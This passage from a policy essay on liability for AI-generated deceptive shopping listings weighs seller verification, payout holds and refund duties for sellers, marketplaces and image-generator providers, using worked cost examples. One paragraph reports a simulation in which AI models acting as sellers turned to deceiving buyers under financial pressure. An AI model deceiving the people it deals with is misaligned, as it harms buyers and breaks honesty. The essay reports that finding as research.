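Stone told Reuters that Meta had rejected the verification company because its process took too long, regardless of cost. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside more effective tools. Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year, that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified, and that Meta had not tried to stall or weaken regulation. But the documents describe a "playbook" for delaying verification, in which Meta would offer regulators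 a voluntary scheme, ask for time to see the results, and after six months make verification compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers. Singapore's staged rule gave the companies a similar path, and Meta's staff boasted internally about stalling regulation there.

The Carousell results strongly support Stone's point that verification is not enough by itself. That is a reason to combine verification with other measures rather than postpone it, since Meta's own tests showed it to be useful.

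Most marketplaces could afford to verify sellers. At $20 a check, a marketplace with a million sellers would spend $20 million. For a small shop with $1,000 in annual sales and a 15% commission, the check would take $20 of the $150 the marketplace earns in the first year and almost nothing after that. A marketplace that skipped the check would save $20 and earn far more than that in commission on the robe seller's 220 orders. Unless it expects to pay refunds or fines, a marketplace has little financial reason to look closely at its sellers.

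### What carries over to AI-generated deceptive listings

Most of the e-commerce scams that Singapore police record are cases where the buyer pays and receives nothing. Phantom products are the closest equivalent to these cases, so the Singapore evidence applies fairly directly to the robe seller, who depends on opening a new shop whenever the old one closes. It would apply a little less well to the fleece blanket, because a buyer who gets something in the post may ask for a refund without contacting the police.

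The evidence is much less relevant to listings that embellish a real product. A clothing shop that uses flattering AI pictures often trades under its real name and expects to stay in business. Chinese marketplaces have good legal reasons to know their sellers' identities, but about half of the respondents to the China Youth Daily survey still said AI product images had misled them. Verification doesn't make a product match its picture, though it helps after the sale by giving a buyer or regulator someone to pursue.

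When a seller is invented, the effect of verification depends on what buyers can see. An identity check confirms that a person exists, but not that they spent forty years making caps. But governments that require verification often want some of the advertiser's details to be public, so that people can see whether an advertisement came from nearby or from the other side of the world. That would have warned Denny Svehla before the purchase. It would also help with robe advertisements like the one Tia Evans saw, which involved no marketplace. Taiwan's rule would have applied to whoever paid for that advertisement.

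Taiwan's percentages concern investment scams and impersonation, so they shouldn't be applied to goods. Investment scams in Singapore cost victims an average of S$75,267 in the first half of 2026, compared with S$2,160 for e-commerce scams. Investment scammers can therefore afford to buy more identities than someone selling $40 robes, so verification might deter product fraud more than investment fraud. On the other hand, scanning software can more easily recognise investment scams and impersonation, since a celebrity promising guaranteed profits is more suspicious than a listing for a red robe. Much of Taiwan's success may have come from such scanning.

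A simulation of a different market helps explain why identity checks can reduce the number of fraudsters without reducing the damage each one does. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) models a market where sellers may offer fake datasets. When buyers and sellers dealt directly, the fraud contamination rate was 29.7%, and each fraud had 1.9 victims on average. A system that combined identity checks, shared records and inspection of the data before sale reduced these figures to 0.1% and 1.2. The same system without inspection had a contamination rate of only 1.4%, but each fraud had 3.0 victims on average.

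The numbers depend on the model's assumptions and can't be transferred to shopping, but the mechanism still applies because a seller can offer the same fake dataset, or the same picture of a robe, to many buyers at once. A seller who passes the identity check can therefore keep taking orders until somebody inspects the goods or complains.

### No study of the INFORM Consumers Act

The INFORM Consumers Act has applied to marketplaces across the United States since June 2023, but nobody seems to have published a study of whether it reduced fraud. FTC staff predicted in *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool* that the law "should thwart many bad actors". Durbin's office collected counts of the accounts that marketplaces have suspended, but those counts don't measure fraud.

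The Act's threshold would make the effect of verification fairly easy to study. A marketplace that verifies only the sellers it has to could compare complaints per thousand orders at shops that had just passed 200 sales in a year and shops that had fallen just short. Fraudulent shops tend to close early, however, and might be more common below the threshold for that reason alone. Researchers could also look for an unusual number of shops that stop at 190 or 199 sales, particularly if several share a bank account or a device. That would be evidence that fraudsters are avoiding the check. The marketplaces already hold all the data, and the FTC could ask for it.

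## How to divide responsibility among sellers, marketplaces and generator providers

Whether a marketplace pays for good identity checks depends largely on who bears the loss when a seller cheats. Economists who study liability generally want the loss to fall on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party will then take exactly those precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent.

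A seller can avoid a false listing at no cost by describing the goods truthfully, so the seller should normally be liable first. For cases where the seller vanishes, the next cheapest precaution is probably for the marketplace to delay the seller's payout. Holding the payment for a $30 item for three weeks costs an honest seller about 17 cents at 10% annual interest. A buyer would have to research the shop to get similar protection, and even ten minutes of research is worth more than 17 cents. A generator provider can't hold payouts because it never handles the money.

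The 17-cent cost of a hold applies to every order, including those from honest sellers. If a hold recovers $27 of every $30 that buyers lose to fraud, it is worth its cost when more than about one order in 156 is fraudulent. That rate seems plausible for shops that opened last week and unlikely for shops with years of satisfied buyers, though nobody seems to have published the figures. A marketplace should therefore hold new sellers' money longest.

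### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

Courts already make people pay for harm that somebody else caused. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs at work, and a bar for serving a customer who then injures someone while driving drunk. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, describe this as the standard response when suing the wrongdoers would predictably fail and someone else can control them or limit the damage. Their subject was computer viruses, whose makers are almost impossible to trace and usually can't afford to pay for the damage. The robe seller is in much the same position, and the marketplace controls both the listing and the payment. The case for making the generator provider pay is weaker because the seller can easily switch to another generator.

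Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, apply similar reasoning to products that people can use to copy works without permission. Whether the maker should be liable depends on the cost of changing the product to reduce misuse, the cost of enforcing the law against users directly, and the product's value to lawful users. These factors support different duties for different companies:

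- A payout hold costs honest sellers little and replaces lawsuits that no buyer would bring, so the case for requiring one is strong.
- A general image generator has great value to lawful users, and marking its pictures costs little. This supports a duty to mark them, not liability for every false listing.
- A tool sold for writing fake reviews has almost no lawful value to lose.

If anything, cheap fakes strengthen the economic argument for holding companies liable for harm they could cheaply prevent, because more people can make fakes and suing each of them becomes impractical. Since *Cox*, however, liability in American copyright law has depended on what the company intended, even if it could have prevented the harm for a few cents. US legislators would therefore have to write the economic test into a statute.

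### Fraudulent sellers among honest ones

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models the problem mathematically. A marketplace charges sellers a fee per sale. Some sellers are honest, while others sell harmful goods that buyers cannot tell from safe ones. In the version for shopping sites, harmful goods cost nothing to make and safe ones cost something. The marketplace can raise its fee to try to drive harmful sellers away, or spend money on screening, which becomes extremely expensive as it approaches perfection.

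If sellers can pay for all the harm they cause, the law needs to hold only them liable, because this keeps the harmful ones out. The difficulty is with sellers who can't or won't pay. Take an item that sells for $30. An honest seller spends $12 on making it and gains $18 before the fee, while a fraudster gains the whole $30. If the marketplace raises its fee to $19, the honest seller leaves and the fraudster stays. A higher fee drives out fraudsters first only if each fraudulent order costs them more than this threshold:

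threshold = difference in gain per sale ÷ difference in probability of harm = ($30 − $18) ÷ (1 − 0) = $12

The probabilities are 1 and 0 because this fraudster always harms the buyer and the honest seller never does. If a fraudulent order costs the fraudster less than $12, only screening works. A marketplace without liability then has no reason to pay for screening, unless buyers are wary enough to spend less on its site.

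Suppose each fraudulent order costs the buyer $35, the price plus $5 worth of trouble, and the fraudster pays none of it. If buyers ignore the risk of fraud, Hua and Spier's formula makes the marketplace liable for $23. The other $12 is what the fraudster keeps after paying a marketplace fee equal to the honest seller's entire profit. The formula subtracts this gain because the model gives harmful sellers' gains the same weight as everyone else's. That is reasonable for someone selling slightly risky chargers but hard to defend for someone selling robes that don't exist. If the fraudster's gains count for nothing, the same equations make the marketplace liable for the full $35.

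Wary buyers pay less on a site where they expect fakes, which reduces the marketplace's income and gives it a reason to screen even without liability. If buyers could see how carefully the marketplace screened and took the whole loss into account, liability would be unnecessary and could lead to too much screening. But buyers can't see this, because marketplaces publish how many listings they block and not how many fakes remain. When buyers can't observe the screening and sellers can't pay, some marketplace liability helps even if buyers understand the risk perfectly.

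This conclusion still holds when fakes are cheap, since the model already assumes that they cost nothing to make. The model's weak point is that its main version fixes the share of harmful sellers and never lets a blocked seller return. Generative AI probably increases that share, which in the model calls for more screening. Sellers who return under new names make each block less valuable. Hua and Spier address this more closely by adding a non-refundable fee for joining. The fee can deter harmful sellers, but only if the marketplace also screens, because otherwise those sellers would pay it and join. An identity check that costs the seller money works in a similar way.

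A payout hold has a larger effect. If it returns $27 of every $30 to buyers, a fraudulent order costs the seller $27, well above the $12 threshold. The fraudster now gains $3 from a sale and the honest seller gains $18, so a $4 fee would drive out only the fraudster. The marketplace then needs less liability to behave well.

### Copies that buyers want

Holding a marketplace liable can hurt buyers if it then removes goods they want. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) models a marketplace where some sellers develop new products and others copy them at no cost. Some copies are legal, and others infringe a trademark or another right. The original maker cannot recover money from the infringer, and buyers always know whether they are buying a copy. To avoid liability, the marketplace must screen to a set standard and remove the infringing copies it finds.

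When marketplaces screen more, the makers of new products face fewer copies and earn more from each buyer. But some buyers may leave because they liked the cheaper copies. Liability encourages new products if few buyers leave and discourages them if many do. If it discourages them, everybody loses, including the copiers, who have less to copy. The marketplace may raise or lower its commission in response, so sellers do not always end up paying for the extra screening.

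This trade-off could apply to the We the Babes T-shirt design that appeared on SHEIN, if the buyer knew it was a copy. It doesn't apply to the robe, because a deceived buyer gains nothing from the fake. Removing the fake should therefore attract buyers, so both effects favour screening.

The model also helps explain why marketplaces do little for some brands. Under fairly mild assumptions, Jeon and colleagues find that the stronger the reputation of a brand that sells only through its own shops, the less reason a marketplace has to remove copies of its products. They give Louboutin as an example.

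Cheap fakes don't change these results either, because the model already assumes that copying is free. Jeon and colleagues also let a new copier enter after each removal, and their main conclusions hold, but the benefit of screening can shrink sharply. If the marketplace catches 90% of new copies and nobody replaces a removed copier, the original product is free of copies 90% of the time. With replacement, their formula gives 47% if each later round counts 10% less than the one before it, and 8% if it counts only 1% less, as it might if a new copier appeared within days. The formula assumes that any copy that gets through stays up permanently, which is too pessimistic when owners and buyers can still report it. Even so, the faster sellers can return, the less screening achieves by itself.

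### What a fraudulent shop earns

The best way to stop fraudulent sellers from returning is to make each new shop lose money. Suppose a shop spends $10 on AI-made listings, makes 40 sales at $30 before the marketplace removes it, and ships nothing. If the marketplace acts only on notice, the shop keeps $1,190. Verification that adds $150 to the cost of an account cuts this to $1,040, which would deter hardly anyone. If the marketplace instead holds payouts and returns 90% of the money to buyers, the shop keeps $110. With both measures, the shop loses $40.

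These figures are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time. The table shows the shop's profit in dollars.

| Assumption | Notice alone | With verification | With a payout hold | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,190 | 1,040 | 110 | −40 |
| A stolen or forged account costs $15 | 1,190 | 1,175 | 110 | 95 |
| One $150 account serves three shops | 1,190 | 1,140 | 110 | 60 |
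| The shop makes 100 sales before removal | 2,990 | 2,840 | 290 | 140 |
| The hold returns only 70% of the money | 1,190 | 1,040 | 350 | 200 |
| Convincing pictures cost $200, as they might have before AI | 1,000 | 850 | −80 | −230 |

The payout hold accounts for most of the drop in profit in every row, but in the original example the hold and verification together only just make the shop unprofitable. The shop becomes profitable again if an account costs less than $110. Carousell's experience in Singapore suggests that fraudsters will look for cheaper accounts by stealing or renting verified ones. Even at a profit of $95 a shop, someone who used AI to open 200 shops would earn $19,000.

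Marketplaces can strengthen both measures cheaply. A list of banned identities stops one account from serving several shops. A limit on new sellers would also help. With both measures in place, the shop breaks even at about 53 sales, so it would lose $10 if the marketplace accepted no more than 50 orders for a new shop until the first parcels arrived. The hold must also return at least 87% of the money, which is another reason to refund every buyer automatically instead of waiting for claims.

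The last row shows where the cost of pictures matters. Under notice alone, the fraud is profitable whether the pictures cost $10 or $200. A payout hold alone would have stopped the shop when the pictures cost $200, but it doesn't now that they cost $10. Generative AI therefore does the most damage to controls that were barely strong enough before.

The seller could send each buyer a $10 fleece blanket so that fewer of them claim their money back. This adds $400 to the shop's costs. With both measures in place, the shop would make a profit only if less than about 53% of the money went back to buyers.

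Holding a seller's money protects buyers better than relying on reputation when the seller plans to disappear. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI models played the sellers. When only reputation restrained them, sellers in financial distress turned increasingly to deception in the later rounds. When the market also enforced sellers' promises through escrow, in which a third party holds the money, their reasoning stayed more focused on compliance, though a price war weakened the effect. AI models in a simulation are not real fraudsters, but real fraudsters also have little reason to protect the reputation of a shop they are about to abandon.

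### Who should answer for each kind of listing

The seller is always the wrongdoer, but someone who buys a product that doesn't exist needs recourse against a party that can be found. The table therefore starts with the party the victim should be able to turn to first.

| Kind of listing | Who answers first, and for what | What excuses the first party | Who answers second, and for what | What excuses the second party |
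|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embellished product | Seller: goods that match the listing, or a refund | The marketplace's own AI added the error and the seller did not approve it | Marketplace: refunds the seller fails to pay, and a review after several similar complaints | The goods match, or the buyer paid outside the marketplace |
| Phantom product | Marketplace: a full refund to every buyer | The buyer paid outside the marketplace | Seller: repayment to the marketplace, plus any penalty | Proof that it sent the goods shown |
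| Invented seller | Seller: a true identity, location and history | The marketplace's AI invented the story and the seller did not approve it | Marketplace: showing the seller's verified country before purchase, and removing a story after proof that it is false | It showed the country and acted promptly on proof |
| AI-assisted counterfeit | Seller: damages to the trademark owner and a refund to the buyer | The goods are genuine | Marketplace: checking listings against material the owner supplied, removing reported copies and keeping banned sellers out | It did all this, or the owner supplied nothing to check against |

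In the embellished row, the marketplace pays only after the seller has had a chance to refund the buyer. Many of these sellers want to stay in business, and an immediate refund from the marketplace would remove their reason to handle complaints fairly. A phantom seller has no such reason, and making the buyer wait for an abandoned shop to answer helps nobody. For the same reason, the marketplace should refund the buyer of a counterfeit if the seller doesn't.

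The table omits the generator provider because its duties to mark pictures, keep records and act on evidence of fraud are the same for all four kinds. The provider should share liability only if it ignores such evidence, but a company that sells a tool built for deception should be jointly liable from the start.

The marketplace should answer first for a false claim that its own AI added without the seller's approval, whatever the kind of listing.

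### Fault-based, shared or strict liability

Under fault-based liability, a marketplace pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was, and under shared liability, it pays a fixed part of the loss. Hua and Spier (2023) find in *Platform Liability Rules* that both strict and fault-based rules can motivate efficient behaviour. The two rules can still lead a marketplace to spend its money differently.

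Suppose one new shop in 50 is fraudulent and each fraudulent shop costs buyers $1,200, an average of $24 per new shop. For $5 per new shop, the marketplace can buy a check that stops half of these frauds and saves buyers $12. A strictly liable marketplace would buy the check because it would save the $12 itself. If it were liable for only a quarter of the loss, it would save $3, less than the price of the check, and wouldn't buy it. Under a fault-based rule, it would buy the check if the law or a court treated the check as part of reasonable care.

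Suppose the marketplace then introduces a payout hold, which cuts the loss from each fraudulent shop to $120. The check now saves only $1.20 per new shop, so a strictly liable marketplace would sensibly drop it. But a law that required the check would force the marketplace to keep spending the $5. The SHOP SAFE bill's all-or-nothing list of eight steps has the same weakness.

Strict liability therefore seems better for refunds, which cannot exceed the price of the item and which the marketplace can often pay with money it still holds. It also spares buyers from having to prove what went wrong inside the company. Fault-based liability seems better for anything larger, such as fines or damages to trademark owners, because under strict liability a careful marketplace could owe thousands of dollars for one counterfeit handbag it failed to detect.

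Jeon and colleagues offer some support for this division. In their simulations, fault-based liability tends to do better than strict liability when the original maker can rarely prove that an infringing copy caused its losses. Strict liability also gives the marketplace in their model an unwelcome reason to raise its commission, because a higher commission reduces the lost profit it must repay. A buyer who paid for a robe and received nothing can prove the loss much more easily.

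Many scholars worry that strict liability would make online services drop any customer who looked risky. In reply, Lichtman and Posner compare internet providers to restaurants, which benefit neighbouring businesses by drawing crowds but must still meet the health code, even if that forces marginal restaurants to close. They argue that if a service's customers create benefits for others, the government should subsidise those customers instead of excusing the service from taking care.

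Their reply is right in principle but does little for a small shop that loses its account, since no government is likely to subsidise it. Holding payouts while the marketplace waits for evidence is more practical. Marketplaces can also screen too little. Hua and Spier find that this may happen when a marketplace sometimes blocks honest sellers by accident, because it loses fees with each mistake.

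### Fines, refunds and lawsuits

The same payment has different effects depending on who receives it. A refund goes to the person who lost the money, and the marketplace pays more as fraud increases. But fraud that nobody notices doesn't lead to a refund, and refunds attract false claims, as Chinese merchants have learned.

A fine can be set higher than the harm to make up for frauds that go unnoticed. If a regulator finds only one failure in ten, then to give a marketplace enough reason to be careful, the fine over a shop that took $1,200 would have to be $12,000. Fines are best suited to failures that individual buyers cannot see, such as skipping identity checks or letting banned sellers return. But they depend on a regulator with enough staff and interest to investigate, and the FTC has seldom enforced the INFORM Consumers Act.

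Private lawsuits work for trademark owners, who can afford lawyers and may receive large statutory damages, but not for a buyer who has lost $30. Hua and Spier point out that expensive litigation can justify higher damages, because victims need a reason to bring claims. It can also justify having no liability if the lawsuits cost more than the improved behaviour is worth. That imbalance seems a serious risk for small purchases, so an automatic refund enforced by a regulator would be better than thousands of lawsuits. Group actions would still be useful against companies that sell tools for deception.

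In the United States, Congress would probably have to create the refund duty, because Section 230 might block a state law that made marketplaces liable for sellers' false pictures.

### Small marketplaces, large ones and sellers' own websites

New duties could ruin small marketplaces. If 20 fraudulent shops like the one in the example got onto a site that earns $75,000 a year in commission, refunds would cost it $24,000, almost a third of its income. A payout hold would cut that to about $2,400. The hold matters even more to small marketplaces than to large ones, and many could buy it as a service from their payment company.

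The cost of identity checks is harder to reduce. At $20 each, checks on 300 new sellers would cost the same marketplace $6,000. It could charge each seller the $20 and refund it after their first 50 satisfactory orders, which would also make opening and abandoning a shop slightly more expensive. Screening software has large fixed costs, so the law should require it only of large marketplaces.

Small marketplaces should not be exempt from every obligation, because fraudsters would move to them and buyers would have good reason to avoid them. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that rules aimed only at established marketplaces may discourage new ones from entering. The study concerns defective goods, but the finding is also relevant to counterfeits and deceptive listings. If buyers know that the established marketplace must refund them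 and the new one need not, the new one starts at a disadvantage.

A related objection is that liability strengthens the companies it is meant to restrain. Matt Perault made this argument about Section 230 in Competition Policy International (2021), warning that many reform proposals would make it harder for startups to compete with large technology companies. The criticism is fair for any law that prescribes expensive technology, but less persuasive against refunds, which rise and fall with a marketplace's own sales. Large companies would still be better at detecting fraud, since they have more data and better software. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, treat automated monitoring as one reason economics no longer justifies a broad shield against liability, which also suggests expecting more of the companies that can monitor well.

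Payout holds could give large marketplaces another advantage. A marketplace that held an average of $100 million of its sellers' money would earn $4 million a year at 4% interest. It could also threaten to delay payments to a seller who complained. The law should therefore make marketplaces keep the money in a separate account, pass the interest on to sellers and release payments on a fixed schedule.

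The hardest objection to answer is that fraudulent sellers would move to their own websites, as many already have. Suppose the shop in the example moves and spends $8 on social media ads for each sale. It takes in $1,200, spends $330 on ads and pictures, and keeps $870. If card companies reverse half the payments, it still keeps $270, compared with a $40 loss on a marketplace with both protections. A rule that covered only marketplaces would therefore push some fraud elsewhere.

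Moving would still make fraud more expensive, because the shop would have to pay for ads to reach the customers that a marketplace would have supplied. The better answer is to apply the same protection where these sites get paid. If payment companies held new merchants' money for three weeks and returned 90% of it to deceived buyers, the shop would lose $210. Social media companies could also verify whoever pays for the ads, as Taiwan requires. The seller could still ask for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, but would lose many customers by doing so.
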